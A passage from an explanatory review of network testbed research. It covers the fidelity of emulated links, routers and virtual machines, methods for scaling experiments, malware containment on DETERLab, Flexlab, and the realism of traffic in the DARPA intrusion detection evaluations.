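The gaps between packets were the weakest result, with the longest more than 300 times the average. Burtsev and colleagues attribute these delays to the limited accuracy of the clocks. Still, none of the freezes on this link made the sender retransmit a packet. When four machines exchanged a 3-gigabyte file with BitTorrent, each freeze briefly slowed the transfer, but the overall speed stayed about the same. Freezing therefore seems safe for experiments that measure transfers over seconds or minutes, but a freeze during a study of individual packet timing would spoil the measurements.

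The method also makes experiments somewhat less realistic, because the programs no longer run directly on physical machines. Burtsev and colleagues considered Xen too slow and its timers too coarse for the delay nodes, so they wrote separate software to save those nodes. The machines under test were still subject to Xen's limitations.

In a test with one machine that wrote 275 megabytes of data in each session, saving took about 60 seconds and restoring about 35. A user could therefore release the machines overnight and carry on in the morning. After a restore, the system kept copying the rest of the disk in the background, and a disk-heavy program took 19 percent longer to finish. Burtsev and colleagues demonstrated most of this in a test version of Emulab, separate from the public one.

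They also built a prototype that could return an experiment to an earlier moment and continue from there. Each replay started a new branch of the experiment's history rather than repeating the original events exactly, because small differences in timing can change the course of a run. This helps researchers find bugs, since they can go back to just before a failure and try again under different conditions.

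Twenty runs started from a saved state can all begin with exactly the same memory and disk contents. But they will also share anything accidental in that state, such as a half-filled cache, so close agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same agreement among twenty fresh builds.

### Recording everything or keeping the tools light

The best argument for recording everything is that researchers do not know in advance which details will matter. The processor option in the Xen study was one such detail, and a complete disk image would have contained it even if nobody had thought to mention it.

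However, a recording system is useful only if people use it, and DETERLab's developers had already had trouble with this. DETERLab's *Roots of Montage AGent Infrastructure* lists the problems with SEER, the tool that came before MAGI. Adding a feature took only a few lines of code if it fitted a category the developers had planned for, but was cumbersome otherwise. Users more or less had to write in Python. The developers had also built parts of SEER in a hurry for demonstrations and never tidied them up. *The DETER Project* adds that aids for beginners can get in the way of experts, who need little guidance.

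The users in the Utah case studies valued the saved settings and disliked the long waits and the permanent archive. This suggests that a testbed should automatically save a few facts about every run: the parameter values, the versions of the scripts and disk images, the machines it used, and whether it reset the disks first. Users would not have to learn a new language for this. Larger records and workflow languages could be optional, for experiments that run long enough or use enough machines to justify the effort.

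Little evidence supports any of these designs. The workbench's testers worked alongside its designers, and the ping study had nine participants and a trivial task. Neither group tested whether a stranger could rerun an experiment from someone else's record.

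## Where emulated links, routers and machines behave unlike real ones

Even a complete record of an experiment cannot correct errors in the test network itself, such as the Emulab link that ran far below its stated speed. To find such errors, researchers have to run the same experiment on something different and compare the results, as several groups have done for links, routers and whole machines. They found that a test network's accuracy could range from almost perfect to badly misleading, depending on the question.

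### Delaying packets

Zink, Ihle and Menth (2026), in *DPDS*, report that academic researchers still mostly use Dummynet and NetEm to imitate slow or distant links. Dummynet, the program on Emulab's delay nodes, dates from 1997, and NetEm has been part of Linux since 2004.

An emulator can easily produce a constant delay, but delays on real networks vary. If the emulator picks a random delay for each packet, one packet may get 12 milliseconds and the next, close behind it, 8. The later packet must then either wait for the earlier one or overtake it. If it waits, the average delay is longer than the user asked for and the variation is smaller. When Zink and colleagues simulated this with a target of 10 milliseconds, the average was more than double the target in the worst case, and the variation was up to 70 percent too small. If the packet overtakes, which NetEm allows by default, the delays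 are right but the packets arrive out of order, which can slow down TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers.

Zink and colleagues' remedy is to make each packet's delay resemble the previous one. The delay of packet i is Dᵢ = α·Dᵢ₋₁ + (1 − α)·Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is a fresh random value and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This averaging multiplies the variance by (1 − α)/(1 + α), so the random values need a larger variance than the user set. With α at 0.9, they need 19 times as much. Some existing emulators average delays this way, but the researchers found none that makes the correction. In their simulations, the corrected method usually kept the average delay within 1 percent of the target, but it did much worse when the link was nearly full and the delays varied widely.

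NetEm also has trouble with fast links and large networks. On Zink and colleagues' server, it could pass at most 5.1 gigabits per second (Gb/s) through a 100 Gb/s network card. If each of N machines can reach every other, the emulator must imitate N × (N − 1) one-way links, and *Network Emulation in Large-Scale Virtual Edge Testbeds* (2022) shows that each change takes longer as the number of links grows. *Lessons Learned from Building Edge Software System Testbeds* (2024) reports that NetEm took 72 minutes to set up the links for a test network of 500 satellites. The developers' replacement took 4.3 seconds. A wait of over an hour would discourage researchers from rebuilding the network for each run.

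Emulated links can also lose packets that a real cable would deliver. In *Case Studies in Experiment Design on a minimega Based Network Emulation Testbed*, Kocoloski, Hussain and colleagues (2021) used DETERLab with minimega, a Sandia National Laboratories program that builds networks out of virtual machines. Minimega's virtual switches learn where each machine is from the addresses on passing packets, which worked for most of their experiments. But one system they tested rerouted traffic inside the network, so replies could take a different path, addresses seemed to move, and packets were lost. They fixed this by programming the switches in advance with the two ends of each link; otherwise they might have blamed the losses on the system they were testing.

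### One experiment in a simulator and on three testbeds

The differences between routers are clearest under overload. *Fidelity of Network Simulation and Emulation* (Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff, 2008) describes a denial-of-service experiment run in the ns-2 simulator and on Emulab, DETERLab and WAIL, a University of Wisconsin testbed with commercial Cisco routers. Two routers in a row connected a sender to a receiver over 100 Mb/s links, with a round-trip time of 160 milliseconds. The sender transferred data for 250 seconds while another machine sent short bursts of packets through the same routers. Chertov and colleagues ran each configuration ten times and measured how much useful data arrived.

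The bursts do damage because of the way TCP reacts to loss. TCP limits how many packets can be on their way at once, and this limit is called the congestion window. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves the window and then enlarges it again slowly. Chertov and colleagues calculated the average window on the assumption that every burst causes one such cut:

1. Let t be the time between bursts and rtt the round-trip time. The window normally grows by half a packet per round trip, so between bursts it grows by g = t/(2·rtt).
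2. A window of W just before one burst becomes W/2 + g just before the next.
3. After many bursts the window settles into a pattern in which W = W/2 + g, so W = 2g.
4. It then swings between g and 2g. Its average is 1.5g, which equals 3t/(4·rtt).

With bursts 2 seconds apart and a round trip of 0.16 seconds, g is 6.25 packets and the average window is about 9.4 packets. TCP sends roughly one window per round trip, so with the experiment's 1,505-byte packets the transfer would run at about 0.7 Mb/s on a 100 Mb/s link. The formula also assumes that the sender never times out; a timeout would stop the transfer for a while. It has no term for the routers, so it gives the same rate for every testbed.

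The testbeds did not give the same answer, even before the bursts began. These are the speeds of a single transfer without any attack:

| Routers | Average speed (Mb/s) | Standard deviation (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Emulab PCs | 83.9 | 5.9 |
| DETERLab PCs | 88.3 | 0.08 |
| DETERLab PCs with Click software | 90.8 | 0.05 |
| Cisco 3640 | 83.3 | 0.02 |
| Cisco 3640 with address filters | 7.3 | 0.11 |
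| Cisco 7000 series | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Cisco 7000 series with address filters | 6.4 | 0.18 |

Network operators are usually advised to turn on address filters, which block packets with false source addresses. On the Cisco 3640s, the filters cut the speed by more than 90 percent because they forced each packet to take a slower path through the router's software.

The larger Cisco routers occasionally dropped a packet, apparently because of a hardware fault, and this limited a single transfer to 25 Mb/s. Nine simultaneous transfers through the same routers reached a total of 89.8 Mb/s. A researcher would therefore have thought the routers were slow after testing one transfer, or missed the problem after testing nine.

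The results differed much more under attack. Chertov and colleagues used bursts of two intensities. At the higher intensity, the transfer on Emulab was mostly slower than the formula predicted, and it almost stopped when the bursts were most frequent. At the lower intensity, it was faster than predicted. The higher-intensity bursts slowed transfers less on DETERLab than on Emulab, and typically less still in ns-2.

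The difference between Emulab and DETERLab came from the routers. Both testbeds used ordinary PCs as routers, but the bursts kept Emulab's much busier. DETERLab's routers had two processors, a faster internal connection and better network cards, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered most. The researchers tested the explanation that router load was responsible by putting extra load on DETERLab's routers, and the transfers there slowed to Emulab's level.

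They also sent the bursts in the opposite direction to the data. In ns-2 this had almost no effect, because the two directions of a link are separate and the simulated routers have unlimited processing power. On Emulab, bursts at the higher intensity did almost as much harm as an attack in the same direction as the data. Each arriving packet interrupted the router's processor, and a flood on one network card left too little time for the others. The interference nearly disappeared on DETERLab when the PCs ran Click, a router program that instead collects packets from the cards at intervals. The commercial Cisco routers did suffer from attacks in the opposite direction, a weakness that a researcher using only ns-2 or only Click would have missed.

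Default settings also affected the results. A network card's driver queues packets, by default up to 256 on DETERLab and 64 on Emulab. Click has its own queue, which is the one a user would naturally adjust. But a driver queue of 256 with a Click queue of 50 performed much better than a driver queue of 80 with a Click queue of 250. Chertov and colleagues therefore gave the simulated routers a queue of 256, and the ns-2 results then matched Click's when the bursts were more than 10 seconds apart.

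The same approach failed with the Cisco 3640. The attack did much less damage on the real router than in ns-2, even though the simulated queue was set to the router's 40 packets. The router dropped most of the burst on arrival, in an input queue that ns-2 does not model. A simulator tuned to match one router closely can therefore still be inaccurate for another.

*High Fidelity DoS Experimentation* (Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff, 2006), a talk from an earlier stage of this work, argues that every simulator and emulator is accurate only under certain conditions, and that denial-of-service attacks push it outside them. The defaults that changed these results make little difference in most networking experiments. The talk also recommends replacing a commercial router with a PC only if the PC is faster. This avoids adding a bottleneck the real router doesn't have, but a PC that is too fast will hide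 the real router's limits. The Cisco 3640 could forward only about 14,400 small packets a second, and an ordinary Linux PC could outperform it.

Chertov and colleagues saw some value in the disagreement, because the internet also contains many kinds of equipment, and a range of results shows where an attack works and where it doesn't. This is a good argument for using several testbeds, but it doesn't help a reader who has a result from only one.

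Router software raises a similar problem today. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents diagnose network faults, uses five company networks that originally ran on Cisco software. Its developers translated them to open-source routing software in Linux containers, which makes runs easier to reproduce, but some Cisco commands have no exact equivalent there. They kept three networks from an earlier benchmark as a control, so that they could attribute lower scores on the company networks to those networks' complexity. All eight networks use the open-source software, so the control rules it out as the cause of the lower scores, but translation errors remain a possible cause because only the company networks were translated.

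### Physical and virtual machines side by side

Researchers at Sandia had been building large virtual test networks for more than a decade, but few people had checked how closely such networks matched physical ones. To test this, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019), in *Virtually the Same*, had one machine request the same web page from another as often as it could for 90 seconds. They ran this test on physical and virtual machines, ten times for each combination of settings.

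The virtual machines had one of two virtual network cards. The e1000, which is the default in minimega, imitates a real card. Virtio is designed to make virtual machines faster and does not imitate any real card. The table gives the average number of requests per second.

| Link speed and page size | Physical | e1000 | Virtio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s, 500 bytes | 14,420 | 6,476 | 13,590 |
| 1 Gb/s, 1 megabyte | 112 | 113 | 113 |
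| 1 Gb/s, 16 megabytes | 6.97 | 7.05 | 7.09 |
| 10 Gb/s, 500 bytes | 13,080 | 6,734 | 13,631 |
| 10 Gb/s, 1 megabyte | 638 | 144 | 590 |
| 10 Gb/s, 16 megabytes | 50.0 | 13.2 | 44.5 |

With large pages on the slower link, the link was the bottleneck and all results agreed to within 2 percent. On the faster link, machines with the e1000 handled only about a quarter as many large pages as the physical machines.

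The e1000 also had a bug that, in some runs, froze every connection for 13 seconds or a multiple of 13. The packet records showed that the client had acknowledged the server's data, but the server behaved as if it had not. The system logs showed that the virtual card had locked up and the operating system had reset it. Crussell and colleagues planned to discard such runs in future, which is reasonable for measuring the speed of a web server. But other people's experiments may contain the same stalls, since the e1000 is the default. In a study of how quickly a service recovers from faults, a 13-second freeze could be mistaken for a real result.

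The server sent the same number of bytes per request on every kind of machine, but the number of packets varied. On the slower link, a one-megabyte page took about 68 packets on the physical machines, 77 with virtio and 106 with the e1000. The client also needed 547 read operations on the physical machines but only 325 with virtio. The network cards and their drivers split and combine data differently, which doesn't matter for counting completed downloads but could mislead someone testing a security tool that examines individual packets.

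Delays on virtio, the faster virtual card, also varied too little, by 0.10 to 0.16 milliseconds compared with 0.26 to 0.29 on the physical network. An experiment using virtio could therefore miss problems that unsteady delays would cause in a real network.

The closest match was in how the programs used the operating system. Crussell and colleagues recorded every system call (a program's request to the operating system, for example to read data) and calculated how often each type of call followed each other type. The client's pattern had the same structure on all the machines, with nearly identical probabilities. The servers' patterns differed more, with up to 22 percent of the transitions between calls appearing on one kind of machine but not another. After running more than 10,000 experiments, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues reported in *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare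 Virtual and Physical Testbeds* that many sequences of calls became identical once the team ignored repeated reading and waiting.

They had less success reducing the comparison to a single score. They calculated how probable each sequence of calls would be on a physical machine, and the e1000 sequences were far more probable than the physical machines' own. They suspect this happened because their method considered only one previous call at a time.

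The recording tools also changed the results. Without them, the experiments ran 5 to 13 percent faster. The tools slowed the physical machines most because those machines recorded their own packets, whereas the host computer recorded the virtual machines' packets. This made the two kinds of machine look more alike than they were. Crussell and colleagues counted two averages as similar if they differed by no more than 10 percent. For small pages on the slower link, virtio was 6 percent behind the physical machines with the tools on but 13 percent behind with them off, which exceeds that limit. For the largest pages on the faster link, the gap was 11 percent with the tools on and 30 percent with them off.

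The physical tests ran on an older type of computer than the virtual ones, so the newer processors may also have narrowed the gap by offsetting some of the overhead of virtualisation. The results are most useful as a guide to where differences appear, since the percentages would probably differ on other machines.

Running many experiments also exposed faults in the tools. Minimega sometimes failed to clean up after an experiment, and a rare bug in its packet recorder could crash it. Nobody had noticed the recorder bug when setting up a network only a few times.

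### Fitting a large network onto a few machines

In these tests, each virtual machine had a powerful computer to itself. In large virtual networks, the machines usually have to share computers. Crussell and colleagues have begun to measure the effect of sharing by running up to 80 pairs of clients and servers at once. In their early results, performance fell sooner than they had expected. With two or four pairs, however, each pair was sometimes faster than one running alone.

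Sharing PCs is tempting because emulators are harder to scale up than simulators, as *An experimental evaluation of satellite constellation emulators* (2026) points out. In *Large-scale Virtualization in the Emulab Network Testbed* (2008), Hibler, Ricci and colleagues relaxed Emulab's rule of one PC per requested machine to build networks more than ten times larger than the hardware. They argued that many programs need a large network but little computing power, and that students and developers often don't need perfectly accurate performance.

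Emulab used jails, a feature of the FreeBSD operating system, to divide a PC into "virtual nodes". Each virtual node has its own files, programs and network addresses, so ordinary software runs on it unchanged. Each also needs its own routing table, because a packet may pass through the same PC twice while crossing the emulated network, once at router A and once at router B, and the two routers have to send it in different directions.

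The nodes on a PC share one operating system kernel, and none has a guaranteed share of the processor or memory, so a busy server can slow down clients on the same PC. Hibler and colleagues accepted this because jails use few resources, and they hoped to fit at least ten nodes on an 850 MHz PC. They never let two users' experiments share a PC, so the interference stays within one experiment.

To limit the interference, Emulab measures what the nodes use and rearranges them:

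1. The user runs the experiment with plenty of hardware, ideally one PC per node, and Emulab records how much processor time, memory and network capacity each node needs.
2. Emulab packs the nodes onto as few PCs as these figures allow.
3. The experiment runs again while Emulab watches for overloaded processors, disks and networks. Users can add a test of their own, such as a minimum download speed.
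4. If anything is overloaded, Emulab raises its estimates, moves the nodes and tries again.

The aim was to make the nodes "just real enough" for the software in the experiment. One test used a network of 74 nodes, including a web server and 69 clients. When each node had its own PC, the clients on fast individual links completed 2.29 downloads per second. When Emulab packed all 74 nodes onto seven PCs, the rate fell to 1.85 because the server had to share its PC with several clients. After Emulab raised its estimates by 20 percent, it gave the server more room, and the rate returned to 2.29 on the same seven PCs.

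In a test of one file-sharing program with 60 clients, running ten nodes per PC gave results indistinguishable from those on separate machines. With 15 or 20 nodes per PC, some disks were busy all the time, and the total download speed peaked later and at a lower level. Hibler and colleagues point out that a user might still accept the results at 15, depending on the purpose.

Video and audio streaming were harder to pack. The researchers streamed to 20 clients and measured the longest gap between packets, because a long gap can interrupt playback.

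| Arrangement | Longest video gap (milliseconds) | Longest audio gap (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One PC per node | 91 | 211 |
| Packed onto 2 PCs | 470 | 531 |
| Spread over 6 PCs | 92 | 232 |

To spread the experiment over six PCs instead of two, the experimenters declared that each client's link needed 100 Mb/s, a thousand times the rate of the stream. Emulab's monitor normally averages its readings over a second, so it can easily miss an overload that delays packets for half a second. Hibler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not guarantee the timing of events. Users can shorten the averaging period or supply a timing test, but they have to know beforehand that timing matters.

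The largest tests also provide the least evidence of accuracy. Emulab built a 310-node file-sharing network on 74 PCs in 19 minutes, but it did not have enough PCs to run the same network with one node per PC, so the experiment did not establish whether the emulated network performed like a real one. In another test, 416 nodes on 22 PCs ran standard routing software, which found new paths after a link failed. This is good evidence that the software worked correctly, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a real network would recover.

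### Slowing the clock

A laboratory can also imitate more hardware than it owns by running the experiment in slow motion. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006) call this time dilation. They changed Xen so that a virtual machine's clock runs slower than real time. If ten seconds pass in the laboratory for every second on the virtual machine's clock, a 1 Gb/s link seems to carry 10 Gb/s. The processor also seems ten times faster, unless the experimenter limits the virtual machine's share of it. With this method, an old machine on a 100 Mb/s network gave results indistinguishable from those of a modern one on a gigabit network.

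A round trip of 10 milliseconds would seem to take only 1 millisecond, so the experimenter has to make the real delay ten times longer. This version of the method did not correct disk speeds, so disks would seem unrealistically fast.

*DieCast* (Gupta, Vishwanath and Vahdat, 2007) used the same idea to run ten virtual machines on one computer. Each gets a tenth of the processor and runs with its clock slowed by a factor of ten, so it seems to have a whole computer. A disk simulator makes disk speeds realistic, but slowing the clock does not add memory or disk space. Accuracy also falls as the slowdown factor rises, partly because computers can time events only with limited precision.

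Time dilation gives each virtual machine more resources, but a one-hour test takes ten hours at a factor of ten. Because each test occupies the hardware for longer, the testbed as a whole gets no more work done, so Hibler and colleagues preferred their own method for a shared testbed. *Revati* (2026) applies the idea in reverse to software that serves large language models, moving the clock forward to skip the calculations that graphics processors would normally do.

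When an experiment slows time to emulate faster links, every part that affects the result has to run on the same slowed clock. *HybridTE* (2015) describes a test of three methods of directing traffic in a data centre. The emulated network ran 150 times slower than real time so that 66.6 Mb/s links could stand in for 10 Gb/s links, but the program that chose the paths ran at normal speed. A decision that took 150 milliseconds would have seemed to take 1 millisecond in the slowed network, so the program responded almost instantly by that network's clock. All three methods had this advantage, but it most helps methods that need a lot of calculation, so it could change which one performs best.

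## What security testbeds leave out: the open internet, users and ordinary traffic

A security experiment can mislead even when every link and machine in the test network behaves accurately, because much of what matters in a real attack lies outside that network. A worm on the internet reaches strangers' computers and people who open attachments. A program that detects break-ins has to find them among large amounts of harmless traffic. DETERLab's operators deliberately kept the testbed isolated from the internet, so researchers had to create artificial users and traffic.

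### Keeping malware inside DETERLab

*Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* (Benzel, Braden and colleagues, 2007) calls the release of an unknown worm or virus the worst thing that could go wrong. It adds that nobody could truly repeat a security experiment on the live internet, even if running one there were safe.

The main barrier is Emulab's separate experiment network, which has no route out. Firewalls also block outgoing traffic in case somebody plugs a cable into the wrong port. The control network does reach the internet, but the operators know in advance which machines should use it and how, so they can set strict rules for its firewalls and intrusion detection software. When a user returns a machine, the testbed can overwrite the disk with zeros. The operators also hired a team from Sandia to attack the testbed and immediately fixed the several weaknesses the team found.

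Applicants had to describe what would happen if their experiment escaped and explain, for example, why a simulated worm could not infect computers elsewhere. The operators assumed that applicants might be wrong. They also recognised that malicious code hidden in the results could escape when the experimenter copied them out.

Most malware research on DETERLab had avoided these dangers by using simulated worms, which imitate the spreading but infect nothing. For real malware, the operators had to disconnect the testbed from the internet and help run the experiment themselves. Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, in *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed*, proposed a way for researchers to do such work from a distance:

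1. The researcher sends the malware on a disk, and staff attach it to a special machine in the testbed.
2. The researcher builds the network behind its own firewall and tests it without the malware.
3. The firewall closes to everything except a remote-desktop connection.
4. Only then does a control computer outside the firewall switch on the drive that holds the malware, or unlock the files.
5. The researcher runs the experiment through the remote desktop.
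6. Afterwards, the testbed wipes the machines, scans the results with antivirus software and releases the clean files.

The antivirus scan limited remote users to malware that antivirus companies already knew. Ostrenga and colleagues sorted malware into four classes, loosely modelled on the safety levels for handling germs, and planned full support only for the two least risky, which antivirus software could recognise. Newly discovered malware, which defenders understood least, would still need a sealed room.

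According to Ostrenga and colleagues, DETERLab had lost isolation only when someone was changing its control software, for example to add a feature. They concluded that staff should keep this software stable while malware was running.

Caution also led the operators to choose Scalper for an early test with a live worm, because it had been circulating for years and most computers could already resist it. They then found that it no longer spread. Newer versions of the Apache web server had closed the hole it used, and changes to the FreeBSD operating system had also stopped it from copying itself. Benzel and colleagues did record worm traffic from their live-malware tests for use in other experiments.

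### Controlled contact with the outside

A sealed testbed can also change how malware behaves. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues stress that research on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, depends on letting the malware communicate across the internet. A hijacked computer that cannot reach its control server may never receive the order to attack, and an experimenter could mistake the idle malware for a harmless program.

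DETERLab's researchers looked for a way to allow some contact. In *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues argue that a testbed has to block everything only if it knows nothing about the experiment. If the experimenter accepts certain limits on what the experiment does, the testbed can relax its own. They call the two sets of limits "experiment constraints" and "testbed constraints", and they explain the idea with a worm:

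1. The experimenter programs the worm to delete itself unless it receives a "heartbeat" message every 30 seconds. This is an experiment constraint.
2. The testbed sends the heartbeat and stops it from leaving. This is a testbed constraint. Together, the two mean that a worm that escapes will die.
3. A fast worm could still infect many computers in 30 seconds, so the experimenter adds a second limit. The worm may send only one message after each heartbeat.
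4. An escaped copy never receives a heartbeat, so it never sends anything. The worm can spread outside the testbed for one generation at most.

The second limit is harmless in a study of how the worm chooses its next target, but it ruins a study of how fast the worm spreads. To study speed, the experimenter could let the worm run at full speed and restrict it to a small range of addresses that do not work on the internet. That restriction would spoil a large study of how the worm chooses targets. Both sets of limits protect the internet, and the right set depends on the research question. The scheme makes this choice visible, whereas a filter in the testbed might slow the worm without the experimenter knowing.

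The scheme works only if the experiment keeps to its limits. Wroclawski and colleagues say that an experimenter's belief that it will do so is very weak assurance. They prefer to check the code, generate it with the limits built in, or run it inside another program that enforces them. For their first version, they required limits that the testbed could audit.

The version that DETERLab offered to users was less flexible than the worm example suggests. *Risky Experiment Support*, an outdated page of DETERLab user instructions, says that staff had to approve each project. The testbed then added a "tunnel" machine with a firewall to the experiment. Users had to list every outside address and port that their machines needed to contact. If a large website used many addresses, they had to list them all or always connect to the same one. The tunnel recorded any traffic that was not on the list.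 These rules suit an experiment that sends statistics to a known server, but they are a poor fit for malware that keeps changing its control server, because the researcher cannot list the next address in advance.

Such a list also does little to make runs repeatable, because the servers at those addresses may respond differently next month or disappear. Runs could also differ inside the testbed, which connected the tunnel to a randomly chosen, well-connected machine in the experiment. Users could move this connection, but those who didn't might get a different layout in another experiment.

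### Flexlab: real network conditions on controlled machines

Researchers who study ordinary network programs face a milder form of this problem. They could test under real conditions on PlanetLab or repeatable ones on Emulab, but not both. *The Flexlab Approach to Realistic Evaluation of Networked Systems* (Ricci, Duerig and colleagues, 2007) adds that researchers do not know which features of the real network an emulator gets wrong, or which of those features matter to their program.

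The Utah group's Flexlab pairs each Emulab machine with one on PlanetLab and shapes Emulab's links to match the connections between the PlanetLab partners. The simplest version takes one set of measurements before the experiment and keeps the conditions constant. A second version updates the conditions as the experiment runs. Flexlab permanently stores the measurements used by both versions, so a researcher can replay the conditions from any recorded period.

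Stored measurements miss many changes in network conditions, however. Flexlab normally measured delays every 10 minutes and bandwidth about every two and a half hours. To find out how quickly conditions change, Ricci and colleagues sent test packets every two seconds for half an hour and looked for shifts in the average delay. Between two sites on the commercial internet, they found 20 shifts, with a median size of 39 percent. If they had measured every 20 seconds, they would have found only two. Testing much more often would not solve the problem, because test traffic on overlapping paths would interfere with itself.

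The third version avoids this by using the program's own traffic as the test:

1. A small piece of software on Emulab notes when the program sends data and how much, but not the contents.
2. The partner machine on PlanetLab sends the same amount of meaningless data at the same times.
3. The partner estimates the state of the path from the replies. The shortest recent round trip gives the basic delay. The difference between the longest and shortest round trips shows how long packets can wait in a queue. The rate at which data gets through gives the bandwidth, provided that the program is sending enough to fill the link.
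4. Emulab applies these values to the program's real traffic within moments.

Ricci and colleagues tested this version by running the same program on PlanetLab and Flexlab simultaneously. A simple file transfer averaged 2.30 Mb/s on PlanetLab and 2.41 Mb/s on Flexlab. BitTorrent downloads, with one machine supplying a file to seven others, averaged 2.08 Mb/s on PlanetLab but 6.33 Mb/s on Flexlab.

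They suspected that PlanetLab's shared machines were too busy to run BitTorrent properly. They therefore repeated the test with at least a quarter of each PlanetLab machine's processor reserved for their experiment. These are the averages over several runs:

| PlanetLab machines | Runs | Speed on PlanetLab (Mb/s) | Speed on Flexlab (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared as usual | 6 | 2.27 | 5.78 |
| With reserved processor time | 5 | 5.24 | 5.44 |

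The reservation removed almost all of the difference. PlanetLab's network was real, but its machines were unusually overloaded. A researcher who trusted the lower figure because it came from the live internet would therefore have been wrong about BitTorrent.

The version with constant conditions did much worse, and its result depended on what the researchers assumed about shared bottlenecks. When they treated every path as separate, BitTorrent averaged 12.5 Mb/s, about twice the speed in the live version. When they assumed that all of a machine's paths shared one bottleneck, it averaged 5.1 Mb/s. The comparison is slightly unfair because two copies of BitTorrent competed for the network in the live test and only one ran in these tests. Ricci and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much but had not checked.

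Flexlab's developers could not fully validate it, because every environment they might have compared it with had its own distortions. Flexlab also did not remove the conflict between realism and repeatability. Its most accurate version depends on internet conditions at the time of the experiment, while the versions that a researcher can replay from stored data are less accurate. It imports only the internet's delays, bandwidth and packet losses, so a security researcher would still have no outside servers, attackers or users.

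### Inventing users and their traffic

Ordinary traffic matters most in tests of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network or computer for signs of attack. A detector that raises an alarm at every packet will catch every attack, so a fair test must also count false alarms, which come from harmless traffic.

DETERLab kept a library of traffic generators, recordings and sample networks that experimenters could share. Experimenters can produce traffic in several ways, all with drawbacks. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) describes how a group at IBM in Zurich considered modelling how users and servers behave, running the test programs that operating-system developers use to exercise servers, and replaying recordings of a real network. The group leaned towards the test programs but realised that these might distort the number of false alarms.

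MIT's Lincoln Laboratory modelled users so that DARPA, the US military's research agency, could compare several new intrusion detectors it had paid for. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues explain in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that artificial traffic let them attack computers without disrupting a working base and share the recordings without exposing private data. The network was purpose-built rather than a shared testbed, but testbed users face the same choices when they have to supply their own traffic.

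The network represented a fictional Air Force base called Eyrie and the internet around it. Programs simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries, managers and other staff, who sent email, browsed websites, transferred files and logged in to other computers. A modified version of Linux made a few machines appear as thousands. People performed tasks that were too complicated to automate. The amount of traffic, the mix of services and the changes over the day followed measurements from a small Air Force base.

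The first evaluation took place in 1998 and the second in 1999. In the second, eight research sites received three weeks of recordings to train their detectors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* page shows that the first and third weeks contained no attacks, so that detectors could learn normal traffic. The sites then had to find the attacks in two more weeks of recordings. The five weeks contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The detectors raised fewer than ten false alarms a day, but they did poorly on new kinds of attack, and all of them completely missed ten of the 58 types.

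### Was Eyrie enough like a real base?

McHugh's main objection was that the evaluators had not shown that a detector would raise as many false alarms on real traffic as on theirs. They said the two kinds of traffic were similar but published few details of how they had checked. Real networks carry a lot of debris, such as broken packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and some of it looks just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the evaluators had included it. A detector tested without such debris could seem more reliable than it was.

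False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. In McHugh's example, a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of them about real intrusions. It catches all 20 and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other cases, which was DARPA's target. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 51 is real. Suppose instead that a million decisions represent one day, with up to five real intrusions, and that an operator can handle 100 alarms a day. The detector can then raise at most 95 false alarms per million decisions, a rate of 0.0095 percent, which is less than a tenth of DARPA's target.

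The evaluators reported false alarms per day, a number that depends on the amount of traffic. McHugh found average traffic rates between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days of the 1998 training data. A single building with about 100 workstations at Portland State University averaged 500 kilobits per second. He estimated that traffic at megabit rates could raise the number of false alarms per day by a factor of 10 to 100.

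The attacks were not typical either. The 1998 data contained similar numbers of four broad kinds of attack, although in real life probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, were by far the most common. Most attacks also targeted a few machines. One computer received 45 attacks in the test data and another received 28, while most of the simulated computers received nothing worse than a probe. A participant could have reduced false alarms by watching only those few targets. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, but he noted that it would have been easy and within the rules.

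Lippmann and colleagues answered some of these points. They agreed that the traffic was light compared with large commercial and academic sites, but it matched what they had measured when the project began and kept the files small enough to send over the internet. The simple network layout made the tests easier to run. They also reported that the real-world false alarm rates of a detector the Air Force was using were similar to those of a simple reference detector in the 1998 evaluation. This is some evidence that their traffic was realistic, but it involved only one detector in service, and more sophisticated ones might react to different features of the traffic.

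McHugh said the artificial conditions might or might not have mattered, and he did not claim to have proved the results wrong. He thought the evaluators had to show that the conditions did not matter, for instance with a small pilot study.

### Detectors that could recognise the test network

Mahoney and Chan (2003), two researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology, later found that the artificial conditions did matter, at least for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, they compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. They found that certain values in the packet headers, the addressing information at the start of each packet, could separate attacks from background traffic for reasons unconnected with the attacks.

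One of these values was the time-to-live, a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sending computer sets its starting value and each router on the way lowers it by one, so the value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers in between. At Eyrie, separate computers produced the attacks and the background traffic, so the two could arrive with different values. A detector trained only on the background values could then flag an attack from this value alone. It would also raise few false alarms, because the simulated background was so regular. On a real network, harmless packets arrive from many kinds of computer at many distances, so flagging unfamiliar values would be much less useful.

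Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and tested five anomaly detectors on both versions. The detectors found fewer attacks in the mixed traffic, but the reasons for their alarms made more sense.

Rerunning a detector on the Lincoln recordings could not have exposed the time-to-live problem, because every copy contained it. Mahoney and Chan needed real traffic from another source. But real traffic may contain private data, and if a researcher cannot share it, the test is harder for others to repeat.

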